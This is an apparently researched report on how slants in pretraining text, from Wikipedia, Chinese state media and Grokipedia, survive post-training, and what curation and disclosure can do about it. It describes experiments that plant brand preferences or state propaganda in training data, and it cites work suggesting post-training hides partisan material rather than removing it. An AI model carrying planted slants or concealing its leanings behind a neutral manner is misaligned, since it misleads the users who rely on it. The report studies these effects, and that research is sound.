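The correlation for Olmo 3 was 0.91 between the midtraining data and the base model, and 0.96 between the example answers and the model trained on them. Ceron and colleagues take this small rise as a sign that pretraining had already established the match. That seems right for which policies the model favours, but correlation doesn't measure the strength of its stances, and would stay the same if post-training doubled every one of them.

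The study doesn't separate Wikipedia from the other sources, and its sample would be too small for that. If Wikipedia made up the same share of the Dolma 3 sample as of the larger pool (0.067%), the sample contained about 320 Wikipedia articles. At the average rate for Dolma 3, only about 20 of those would be political.

### Planted preferences

Researchers can test cause and effect by planting a preference in the pretraining text and measuring it before and after post-training. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on web text mixed with short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave each model pairs of new passages, identical except that the two brand names were swapped, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the passage favouring the brand promoted in pretraining. They repeated the test after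 training the models on ordinary chat and safety examples.

The table shows the results when the planted passages made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The shifts are in percentage points, relative to a model of the same size trained without the planted passages.

| Model size (parameters) | Shift in the base model | Shift after post-training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
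| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Every base model picked up the preference, but post-training left less than 15% of it in the two largest. With less planted text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a slightly larger share, about 18% to 21%, but that share amounted to only two or three percentage points. With 20 test passages for each pair of brands, a shift that small equals one or two passages out of 60 and could easily be noise.

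The planted preference was large by the standards of a Wikipedia edit. Graf and colleagues trained the largest model on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose (0.001%) came to about 520,000 tokens, enough to repeat their 40 short passages hundreds of times.

Some of the preference may have survived without showing up in the test. Graf and colleagues tested the base models in the same format as the planted passages, but the post-trained models in a chat format. The largest model is also tiny by current standards, so the fading might not continue in commercial-size models.

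### State media

Waight and colleagues found that a broader slant did survive. Five of their six studies are about China, and they start with text the state had scripted or selected. In the web collection they searched, about 3% to 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions closely matched such text, depending on the keyword.

To check whether companies had trained commercial models on this text, Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. This suggests the companies had trained on the state's wording, but not that it had changed the opinions the models express.

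The training experiment used Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. The researchers continued pretraining separate versions of it, each on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind, either scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, or general web pages. They then post-trained every version on the same English instructions and compared each version's answers with those of a model given the same post-training but no extra Chinese text. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government.

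After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to nearly 80% of questions asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but weaker. When Waight and colleagues asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original version answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

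This is good evidence that post-training doesn't always remove a slant. It doesn't show how much post-training weakened the slant, because the study compared only post-trained versions. The conditions also favoured a large effect. The state text came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and the model had little other Chinese text to counteract it. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely these conditions resemble the way companies train their models.

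They therefore looked for the same slant in commercial chatbots, which had already been through their developers' post-training. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that research assistants could compare them in one language. The research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Other chatbots showed the same pattern, including on questions from real users.

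The last study covered 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, chatbots tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. This is a correlation, and the languages may differ in other ways, such as how patriotically people write regardless of what the state publishes. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and base their case on all six together.

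The researchers have repeated some of the tests on newer models. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, reports the same relationship with press freedom and lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models tested. It leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions.

A second page, *Memorization Evidence*, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state's phrases. Part of that increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment, and they could write four times as much, which gave the scoring program more text to search for a match.

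### Which slants last?

The brand preferences mostly faded and the state media's slant didn't, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why. The model in the state media experiment was ten times as large as the largest one in the brand experiment, and it was trained on the slanted text last. The breadth of the text probably mattered too. The brand passages taught one narrow preference, while thousands of news articles apply the same attitude to many people and events. A few weeks of chat examples about other things would be unlikely to reverse that attitude.

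Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of a particular kind of content, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health bodies also influence models this way, so the mechanism isn't limited to propaganda.

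English Wikipedia doesn't fit these conditions well. It supplies a small part of the text on most political subjects, and English has more competing material than any other language. Links to its articles can spread consistent wording from their titles, such as "Gaza genocide", but state phrases spread much further. Only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state text came from a known government or news site.

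A small-language edition fits much better, especially if the language has few other sources online. The influence of the Croatian Wikipedia's false description of Jasenovac might have survived chatbot training if other Croatian websites repeated it. But an encyclopedia doesn't usually repeat one message across thousands of articles as a propaganda department does, so the size of the effect in the Chinese experiment doesn't apply to Wikipedia.

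A broad slant that English Wikipedia shares with the newspapers it cites could also survive post-training, even without Wikipedia in the training data, because so many sources repeat it.

### What post-training adds

Developers can also introduce a slant in post-training, often without intending to. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same base models on two popular sets of example answers. One was WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and the other was Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that a language model wrote. At intervals during training, they asked the models questions such as whether a country should stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

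Training a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only one point and that of an answer supporting immigration by 15. The base model was the same, so the example answers must have caused the difference. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models more neutral because GPT-3.5, which supplied its answers, tended to avoid taking sides. One company's decisions about its chatbot can therefore affect other developers' models.

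Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the next stage, training on preference judgements, usually changes little. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express almost the same values, so the model has little to learn from the contrast. Some of the changes they measured were large, though. On climate change, one method raised supportive answers by 27 points, while another raised them by one.

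Preference training can also reintroduce values from pretraining. Many developers use a reward model, a program that scores an assistant's answers during post-training, and they usually build it from another language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

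More generally, the Llama group favoured words about individual achievement and the Gemma group favoured words about relationships. The underlying pretrained models differed in the same way. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap between Llama and Gemma had largely closed after about 100,000 preference judgements. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of training. The study can't trace these differences to particular texts, and a preference between single words may have little effect on a long answer. But it shows that reward models, which developers use to correct a model, can carry values from pretraining too.

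Earlier comparisons of base and post-trained models often found that post-training increases a leftward lean, according to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). The size of the change varies a good deal between models. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the bias score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 12.8 to 28.7 after post-training, with wide margins of error, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama's score barely moved (9.2 to 9.4). *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that post-training also shifts different models' values in different directions.

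Some base models may seem neutral only because they are bad at answering questions. The base version of OLMo in the 2025 test answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, so its answers are not evidence of its politics. This is another reason to be cautious about Bladon and Bent's near-neutral base models.

### Hidden or removed?

Many current assistants answer political questions by listing arguments on each side. This could mean that post-training removed a slant, or only that it taught the model not to express one. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, most about politics, history or science.

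The base model favored different political sides on different issues. It continued a sentence about abortion access by calling it "a right, not a privilege", and one about Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, by calling it a disaster. The post-trained version described both neutrally. Much of what the base model had learned was therefore how to write in several partisan voices, and the opening words seem to have determined which one it used.

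Tam then examined the models' internal activity. Tam trained a simple classifier on 190,491 tweets from members of Congress to tell Republican from Democratic tweets by the activity they produced in the post-trained model. Given one tweet from each party, it could tell which was which about 94% of the time. But of five activity patterns that Tam linked to partisan arguments, some appeared in the base model and none appeared in the post-trained model on any of the 84 sentences. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan material in the model but disconnected it from the output.

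That conclusion is plausible for this model, but a model can recognise partisan language without having a slant. A neutral writer also has to know what each party sounds like. Tam tested only one model, and companies generally don't release the base versions of their leading assistants, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those assistants.

A better sign of a hidden slant is that it comes back when the question doesn't allow a balanced answer. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) gave several models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that requires them to agree or disagree with each statement, and all of them came out as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. Tam argues that such results may be an artifact of the format, because a model that would normally present both sides has to choose one. This explains why the two kinds of test disagree, but the forced answers still matter,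 because people ask chatbots for one-word answers, and researchers and companies use models to grade or sort text, which also requires a choice.

Research on race supports the same conclusion. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a study in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt stated someone's race, but substantial bias when the only clue was that the person wrote in African American English. The bias was especially strong in models trained with human feedback. Those models seem to have learned to be careful when someone mentions race, rather than to treat people equally.

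If political post-training works similarly, it should hide slant best on well-known controversies. An assistant asked about Gaza will probably give several views, whatever was in its pretraining text. It should be less likely to do so when asked what AGRA has achieved or who a minor nineteenth-century politician was, because neither question looks political. Tam's models gave much the same advice on cooking a steak before and after post-training. An encyclopedia's choice of facts about an obscure subject may survive post-training just as easily, if the base model learned those facts.

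## Can developers curate the bias away?

In post-training, developers can correct only the slants they know about. They could also change the training text itself by choosing which articles, versions and sources to include. Most of these options are inexpensive, but researchers have tested few of them on Wikipedia, and all of them give somebody power over what the model learns about contested subjects.

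### Three versions of one article

In the earlier hypothetical about the dam, a developer downloads Wikipedia on 1 June 2026. By then, the article on the dam has had three versions of its opening.

- Version A stood from January 2022 to 9 April 2026. It said that the dam supplies electricity to 400,000 homes and ended the spring floods. An employee of the dam's operator wrote it without disclosing the job.
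- Version B stood from 10 April to 29 May. It kept those facts and added that the reservoir drowned eleven villages and that fewer than half of the displaced families received compensation.
- Version C has stood since 30 May. It calls the dam a humanitarian disaster that drowned eleven villages, and doesn't mention the electricity. The page now has a banner warning of a neutrality dispute, and administrators have locked it.

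| Rule | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Use the latest version | Version C |
| Leave out disputed articles | Nothing from this article, but still the operator's press releases and any news reports |
| Use the version that stood longest | Version A |
| Go back to the 1 May snapshot if the opening has changed since | Version B |
| Keep warnings as labels | Version C, marked as disputed and locked |
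| Add other language editions | Version C and, for example, an article by editors in the country downstream |
| Add sources to fill gaps | Version C and the villagers' own accounts from a local archive |
| Correct the model in post-training | Version C, then example answers that give both sides of disputes about dams |

Version B is the best of the three because it covers both the benefits and the harm. Only the comparison with an older snapshot leads the developer to it, and only by luck. If that snapshot had been from 1 April, the developer would have ended up with the employee's version.

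### Leaving disputed articles out

A developer who wants to leave out disputed articles needs a list of them. Wikipedia's editors maintain a category for controversial topics, and Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 3,152 titles from it for *What did Elon change?* (2025). Yasseri and colleagues devised an edit-war score in 2012 that identified about 12,000 articles. Which articles a developer leaves out therefore depends heavily on who draws up the list and how.

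Dropping the 3,152 articles would remove only about 0.04% of the English edition, but the model would still learn about the same subjects from news sites, blogs and forums, which may be more partisan. Command-R was less partisan about disputed territories when it had access to Wikipedia. This suggests that removing the articles could make a model more one-sided, although that test didn't involve training. Giving disputed articles less weight has the same drawback in a milder form.

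The rule would also reward people for starting edit wars. If developers were known to drop disputed articles, a company could get an embarrassing article about itself out of the training data by provoking one.

### Going back to an older version

Short-lived edits are the easiest to remove, because snapshots are public and a program can compare them. In the earlier invented example, keeping only text that was already there 30 days before would remove all the vandalism but only 60 of the 2,190 paid edits, which lasted three years each. To remove all the paid edits, the developer would have to go back three years and lose everything that other editors had added or corrected in that time.

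Those corrections may be valuable. Greenstein and Zhu found less bias in articles with more revisions, which is a reason to prefer the latest version, though this is only a correlation. Choosing the version that stood longest is even worse if manipulators control the site. On the Croatian Wikipedia, that rule could easily have selected the false description of Jasenovac.

Comparing snapshots can at least reveal deletions, which reading the current article can't. A developer who compared snapshots from 2019 and 2022 could have noticed that the article on AGRA had lost its section on evaluations, if nobody had restored it by then. Someone would still have to judge whether the deletion was justified, and editors make far too many deletions for a developer's staff to check them all.

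Developers can prefer older text without having an opinion about dams or farming programmes, but that isn't neutral, because it favours whoever wrote first, as Wikipedia's own rules do when editors can't agree.

### Keeping the warnings

A developer could also keep the latest version of an article and put a short label in front of it, such as "neutrality disputed, editing restricted". The model would then learn to predict the article's words given that label. If loaded sentences were more common in articles labelled as disputed, the model could learn to associate the label with loaded language, and the developer could later put "undisputed" in front of a prompt to get more careful text.

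Labeling articles this way adds a few tokens to each and deletes nothing. The editors who place banners and the administrators who lock pages still decide which articles count as disputed. But their labels don't reliably indicate slant. Some fiercely disputed articles have had no banner, and administrators also lock pages to keep vandals out. In the dam example, the label would mark Version C as disputed but wouldn't show that it leaves out the electricity.

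It is also unclear whether the caution would carry over to a chatbot, since users don't label their questions. A university group could test this by training two small models on the same articles, one with labels and one without, and comparing how firmly the disputed claims are worded in each model's answers. The revert estimates in Wikimedia Enterprise's dataset might work better as labels than banners do, because they cover every article.

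### Adding languages and sources

Combining language editions works well if one edition is wrong and the others are right. Four larger editions described Jasenovac accurately, so including them with the Croatian edition in a model's training data would have provided strong evidence against the Croatian version. Yasseri suggests that AI could help editors carry knowledge from one edition to another, which would improve the articles themselves.

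Large editions can agree and still be wrong. The local edition may be the only one whose editors know about a Bengali poet or a Nigerian election, and a rule that follows the majority would override them. For a dispute between two countries, such as the one over Balhae, the developer has to decide whether to weight the editions equally or give the larger one more weight.

Developers can give small languages more weight by repeating their text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. Tilde repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times and gave all the languages roughly equal shares of the data at the start and end of training. Professional editors then found fewer than one mistake per 100 words in the model's Latvian, compared with about three for EuroLLM, another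 European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2.

The effect on knowledge was smaller. TildeOpen scored about the same as EuroLLM on translated American knowledge tests and about four points higher on national school exams, while Gemma 2 beat both. Bergmanis and colleagues didn't train a version without the repetition, so its exact contribution is unknown, but repeating an encyclopedia can't add facts that its editors left out.

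To fill a gap, a developer needs new text, such as digitised local newspapers, transcripts of interviews or the tables in government reports. This is the only option that could supply the villagers' side of the story if no website has it. It is also the most expensive, and the developer has to decide whose accounts are worth collecting. A developer with money for one archive might have to choose between the villagers' interviews and the engineers' memoirs.

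Post-training is much cheaper, and developers can repeat it after they find a problem. But a person who has never heard of the eleven villages can't write an example answer that mentions them. Post-training data can also be more one-sided than the text it is meant to correct, as Olmo 3's was.

### Does ordinary filtering help?

Developers already filter their data heavily for quality, but this does not seem to remove the slant. Ceron and colleagues found that the four corpora used before post-training all leaned left and contained similar stances, although their developers had selected the text in quite different ways.

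This isn't a clean test of filtering, because the four corpora draw on much of the same web and Ceron and colleagues didn't measure the text before and after each filter. Still, the result is unsurprising, because these filters mostly remove spam and duplicates and favor clear writing, which both sides produce. A developer who wants to change the political direction of a corpus probably has to select text by its political content.

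Tilde filtered its Russian training data for state propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had filtered training data in this way before. They first removed websites on public and custom blacklists, in every language, including sites under European Union sanctions and the Pravda network. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so they had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

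Bergmanis and colleagues justify the filter by pointing to Russian law. Most Russian text on the web comes from Russia, where public opposition to the war in Ukraine can lead to 15 years in prison and the state punishes dissent from its position on LGBT rights. The text is one-sided on these subjects because the law silences dissent, not because Russians agree. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that the text in the corpus's other languages comes from places where people can express a range of views.

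Bergmanis and colleagues describe the removal of sanctioned websites as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. That is debatable, since by their own account the sanctions prohibit broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, which isn't obviously the same as training on it. The topic filter is clearly an editorial choice. It removes documents for their subject, not their position, so it could easily remove an exile's essay against the war along with the propaganda, and it could also remove a gay Russian's account of daily life. They concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

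The filter also reflects a political judgement about which countries' texts to trust. The corpus includes 35.6 billion tokens of Turkish, and Turkey prosecutes journalists too, but Tilde applied the topic filter only to Russian. The judgement may still be right, because when a government imprisons people on one side of an argument, the remaining text is a poor sample of what people think, and a developer who trains on it unfiltered passes the censorship on. A filter that distinguished the position a text takes from the subject it covers would have been easier to defend.

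Nobody knows whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues ran no tests for political bias and warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. They say that the standard tests don't cover most of the model's languages and that training a second model for comparison would have cost too much. Those are good reasons not to test for stereotypes in 34 languages, but they could have trained two much smaller models, one with the deleted 5% and one without it, and compared their answers to Russian-language questions about Ukraine.

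### Replacing Wikipedia with Grokipedia

A developer who distrusts Wikipedia could instead train on Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI presents as a less biased alternative. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) quotes Musk explaining that programmers told the Grok model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (CJR, 2026) reports that Grok had also begun to make more than three-quarters of the suggestions, and accepted about two-thirds of its own.

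Much of Grokipedia's text therefore still comes from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared almost all of its original 885,279 articles with Wikipedia's and found that 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Those articles stayed close to the Wikipedia versions. Grok had rewritten the others more freely, and 11.7% of them cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. The whole site had 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum that Wikipedia didn't cite at all.

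This comparison somewhat favours Wikipedia. The blacklist is Wikipedia's own, Grokipedia's longer articles have more room for bad sources, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise. But Wikipedia also did better under outside reliability ratings, with highly rated websites receiving 27.4% of its citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

The effect can be serious on subjects where the evidence strongly favors one side. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an entry on vaccines and autism that prominently features discredited researchers and retracted papers. A developer who replaced Wikipedia with such a source to remove a political slant would add a medical error.

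Grokipedia's political slant varies between articles. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited subjects. In the Grokipedia articles that differed most from Wikipedia's, the news sources shifted to the right, mainly in history and religion and in literature and art. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), however, both encyclopedias drew on left-leaning news sources across all the articles.

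*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* explains why its biographies of Republicans moved right while those of Democrats stayed in place on average. For each sentence, a classifier estimated how likely the author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. The difference between the two, averaged over the article, is its lean. For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the change from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was roughly

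shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

where the score is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves right by 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The line crosses zero at about −0.3, so moderate Democrats move right, the most liberal ones move left, and the average hardly changes.

The paper concludes that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' differences instead of favouring a party, which is only partly right because the formula also moves a politician in the exact centre to the right. The classifier can't reliably tell an author who holds conservative views from one who describes them, so some of the exaggeration may come from longer accounts of what each politician believes. Vlahos and colleagues found a similar pattern by another method. Politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation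 in how favourably four language models rated their Grokipedia articles, but only 6% for their Wikipedia articles.

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that the two encyclopedias tell largely the same stories, but that Grokipedia uses more moralised language and emphasises conflict more. In Brazilek and Dunn's experiment, moral language made small models more favourable to animal welfare than neutral language did. If the same holds for politics, a model could absorb more of Grokipedia's attitudes than of Wikipedia's from the same number of words.

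Adair, a journalist with an entry on both sites, says Grokipedia finds details and context that Wikipedia lacks and sometimes adds balance. But Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him contained 32 errors, while Wikipedia's 700-word article had none. Corrections can also stall. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that none of the articles they checked changed for more than three months after 24 April 2026. Updates resumed in late September.

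Chatbots already cite Grokipedia, though far less often than Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson give figures from the marketing company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025) lists Wikipedia among the five sites ChatGPT cites most. These citations come from live lookup, so they don't show whether anyone trains on Grokipedia. Training on it would be easy, because Triedman and Mantzarlis have published a copy of nearly the whole original site for researchers.

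### Who should decide?

The main objection to this curation is that it moves the dispute from public talk pages to a company's private choices. Anyone can read the argument over "Gaza genocide", and experienced editors can join in. If a developer quietly drops the article or goes back to an older title, users of the model can't see or contest the decision. DiResta and Robertson make a similar point about Grokipedia, quoting a study's claim that Wikipedia's openness "renders bias visible and contestable". In CJR, the researcher Ryan McGrady calls Grokipedia "a return to top-down knowledge".

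Developers can reply that using Wikipedia as it stands is also a choice. Somebody picks the snapshot date, decides to strip out the banners and references, and sets Wikipedia's weight in the training data. In the dam example, a developer who does nothing special trains the model on Version C, which had been up for two days. The model then learns that version's account of a humanitarian disaster, even if the developer didn't mean to take a side.

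The reply is correct, but not all choices are equal. A developer can apply a rule such as "use text that has survived for a month" without having an opinion on any article, and can adopt it before knowing whom it will help. Deleting Russian documents about history, by contrast, requires a view about Russia. A developer who makes many decisions like that is acting as an editor, but without the duties Wikipedia's editors have to cite sources and answer objections.

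Sometimes a developer should replace an article anyway. The Croatian Wikipedia had talk pages too, but administrators blocked the people who used them to object. Historians outside Wikipedia had established what Jasenovac was, so replacing the Jasenovac article would have corrected a falsehood, and keeping it out of respect for the volunteers would have been a mistake. But much of the dispute over the "Zionism" article is about emphasis, which a developer has no better claim to settle than the editors do.

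Developers also cannot avoid the problem by letting a model judge which articles are neutral. Vlahos and colleagues used four models with the same definition of neutrality, but Claude rated 35% of the Wikipedia articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 90% neutral. A developer who kept only those rated neutral would discard about two-thirds of the articles using Claude and a tenth using DeepSeek.

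## What would tracing and disclosing sources achieve?

Outsiders usually can't find out which version of an article a developer trained on. The developer could change that by publishing the text's provenance, the record of where each piece came from, who changed it and when. Doing so wouldn't require taking a side in any dispute. Wikipedia already has most of this record because it keeps every revision, but developers discard it when they clean the snapshot.

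### The record for one sentence

Suppose the developer in the dam example trained its model on the snapshot of 1 May 2026, when the article still contained a sentence written by the operator's employee: "The dam supplies electricity to 400,000 homes and ended the spring floods." A full record for that sentence might look like this.

| Item | Invented entry | Who has it today |
|---|---|---|
| Revision that added the sentence | Number 1065214380, 12 January 2022 | Wikipedia, publicly |
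| Editor's account | "Weirkeeper" | Wikipedia, publicly |
| Cited source | The operator's annual report | Wikipedia, publicly |
| Snapshot | 1 May 2026 | The developer |
| Dataset version | Cleaned text, version 2 | The developer |
| Weight | 3 (once in pretraining, twice in midtraining) | The developer |

The file would fit on a cheap memory stick. English Wikipedia's 4.3 billion tokens come to about 170 million sentences at 25 tokens each, so if each record takes 100 bytes, the file is about 17 gigabytes. Authorship is harder to record, because several people may have worked on the same sentence. WikiWho, an existing program, traces each surviving word to the revision that introduced it, so a record could name more than one account.

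Suppose administrators ban Weirkeeper in July for undisclosed paid editing. An auditor with these records could list every sentence by that account in the model's training data and how often each one was used in training. The auditor could also find every sentence that rests only on the operator's own reports. Neither search requires access to the model.

But the auditor couldn't tell whether Weirkeeper's sentence changed any of the model's answers. If the model describes the dam mainly as a source of electricity, it may have learned that from the operator's press releases. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model without the sentence, or estimate the sentence's influence with a method such as MAGIC.

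Records of this kind also miss deletions, because a sentence removed before the snapshot isn't in the data. The auditor would have to read the AGRA article's public history to find the section on evaluations that the accounts cut.

For some open models, an outsider could do much of this today. Olmo 3's developers released the training text and said their Wikipedia snapshot was from March 2023. Someone could take the 26 accounts that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism linked to paid editing and check how much of their wording was still on Wikipedia that month. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows which snapshot it used, if any.

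### Matching answers to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that searches a model's training data for the words in its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps. The program splits the answer into tokens. For each token that begins a word, it finds the longest run of text starting there that also appears word for word in the training data. It then trims the matches so they don't cut words in half, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

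The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in order of the text that follows it, much as a dictionary lists words. Each comparison halves the part of the list that could contain the match, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons.

In one example, a model wrote a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, and the matches included "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Those words could have come from Wikipedia, a copy of Wikipedia or a fan site. The model might also have produced them without seeing that exact wording, since it had presumably been trained on many pages about her Eurovision win and many other biographies. A match shows that the model could have learned from a passage, but not that its answer would have been different without that passage.

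The lack of a match doesn't rule out influence either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents share.

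Prose has the same problem. If a model repeats text from the version of Wikipedia that Qwen rewrote for NVIDIA, the search may lead to the rewrite and not to the original article or its editors. Slant also often has no fixed wording, so OLMoTrace would find little if a model always mentioned the dam's electricity before the flooded villages but used different words each time.

The tool also needs the entire training corpus. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish theirs, so outsiders depend mostly on what the law requires these companies to disclose.

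### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. Older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends this requirement to open models and to every stage of training. Much of the detail is meant for copyright holders, but the Commission also wants the summaries to help researchers study the data's limitations and businesses judge its diversity.

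The template requires little disclosure about Wikipedia. A company has to name a public dataset only if it is larger than 3% of all public training data of the same type, such as text. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, about 70 times the size of English Wikipedia. The company can describe smaller datasets in general terms. Upweighting Wikipedia probably makes no difference, because the Commission measures a dataset's size after filtering and doesn't mention repetition.

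For websites it crawls itself, a company must instead list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or fewer if it is a small company. Wikipedia would almost certainly be on that list. But a company that downloads a snapshot of Wikipedia, or gets its pages from Common Crawl, hasn't crawled the site, so this rule doesn't apply. For model-generated text, the company has to identify the model but not the source material. A developer who trains on rewritten Wikipedia articles could therefore name Qwen without mentioning Wikipedia.

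Companies don't have to disclose the exact mixture of sources either. They can give the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They also don't have to disclose the articles that a chatbot looks up while answering.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, sounds more demanding. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, it requires companies to disclose the sources and owners of their datasets and the number and types of data points. But OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems together in a few paragraphs. It refers to "publicly available data" and "trillions of tokens" without naming any datasets. Johnston thinks the companies aren't taking the law seriously, and OpenAI's page supports that view. Johnston also thinks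 an AI wrote Anthropic's California disclosure, judging by its style, though style is weak evidence of that.

### What the companies have published

The European summaries contain more, though the amount varies widely. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades them for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their legal rights. The table lists the grades from its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, for four summaries from July to September 2026.

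| Model | Large public datasets named | Wikipedia data named? | Crawled websites named | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1 | No | 0 | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | No | 0 | C | D+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | 22 | Yes | 2 | B | C+ |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | 18 | No | 0 | B+ | A+ |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only one large public dataset, Common Crawl. It also lists "reference materials", which may or may not include Wikipedia. The 3% rule may allow OpenAI to leave Wikipedia out. OpenAI's list of websites seems less likely to meet the template's requirements, because it gives only types of site, such as "legal and government resources". In the same section, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "text-based reference sites" and domains such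 as .com, .org and .net.

NVIDIA names Wikimedia's snapshots and links to their public download page, but doesn't give their date or weight. It can evidently provide a date, because its summary for an earlier model, which learned to read text in images partly from Wikimedia pages, links to the snapshot of 1 March 2025.

Apertus is an unusual case. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) links to its large datasets and to the code for preparing them. The developers say they exclude material under share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a text to publish the result on the same terms. Wikipedia uses such a licence, so the policy would seem to rule out training on a snapshot of the site. Wikipedia's text could still be in the training data through the web collections, but the summary gives no figure for how much.

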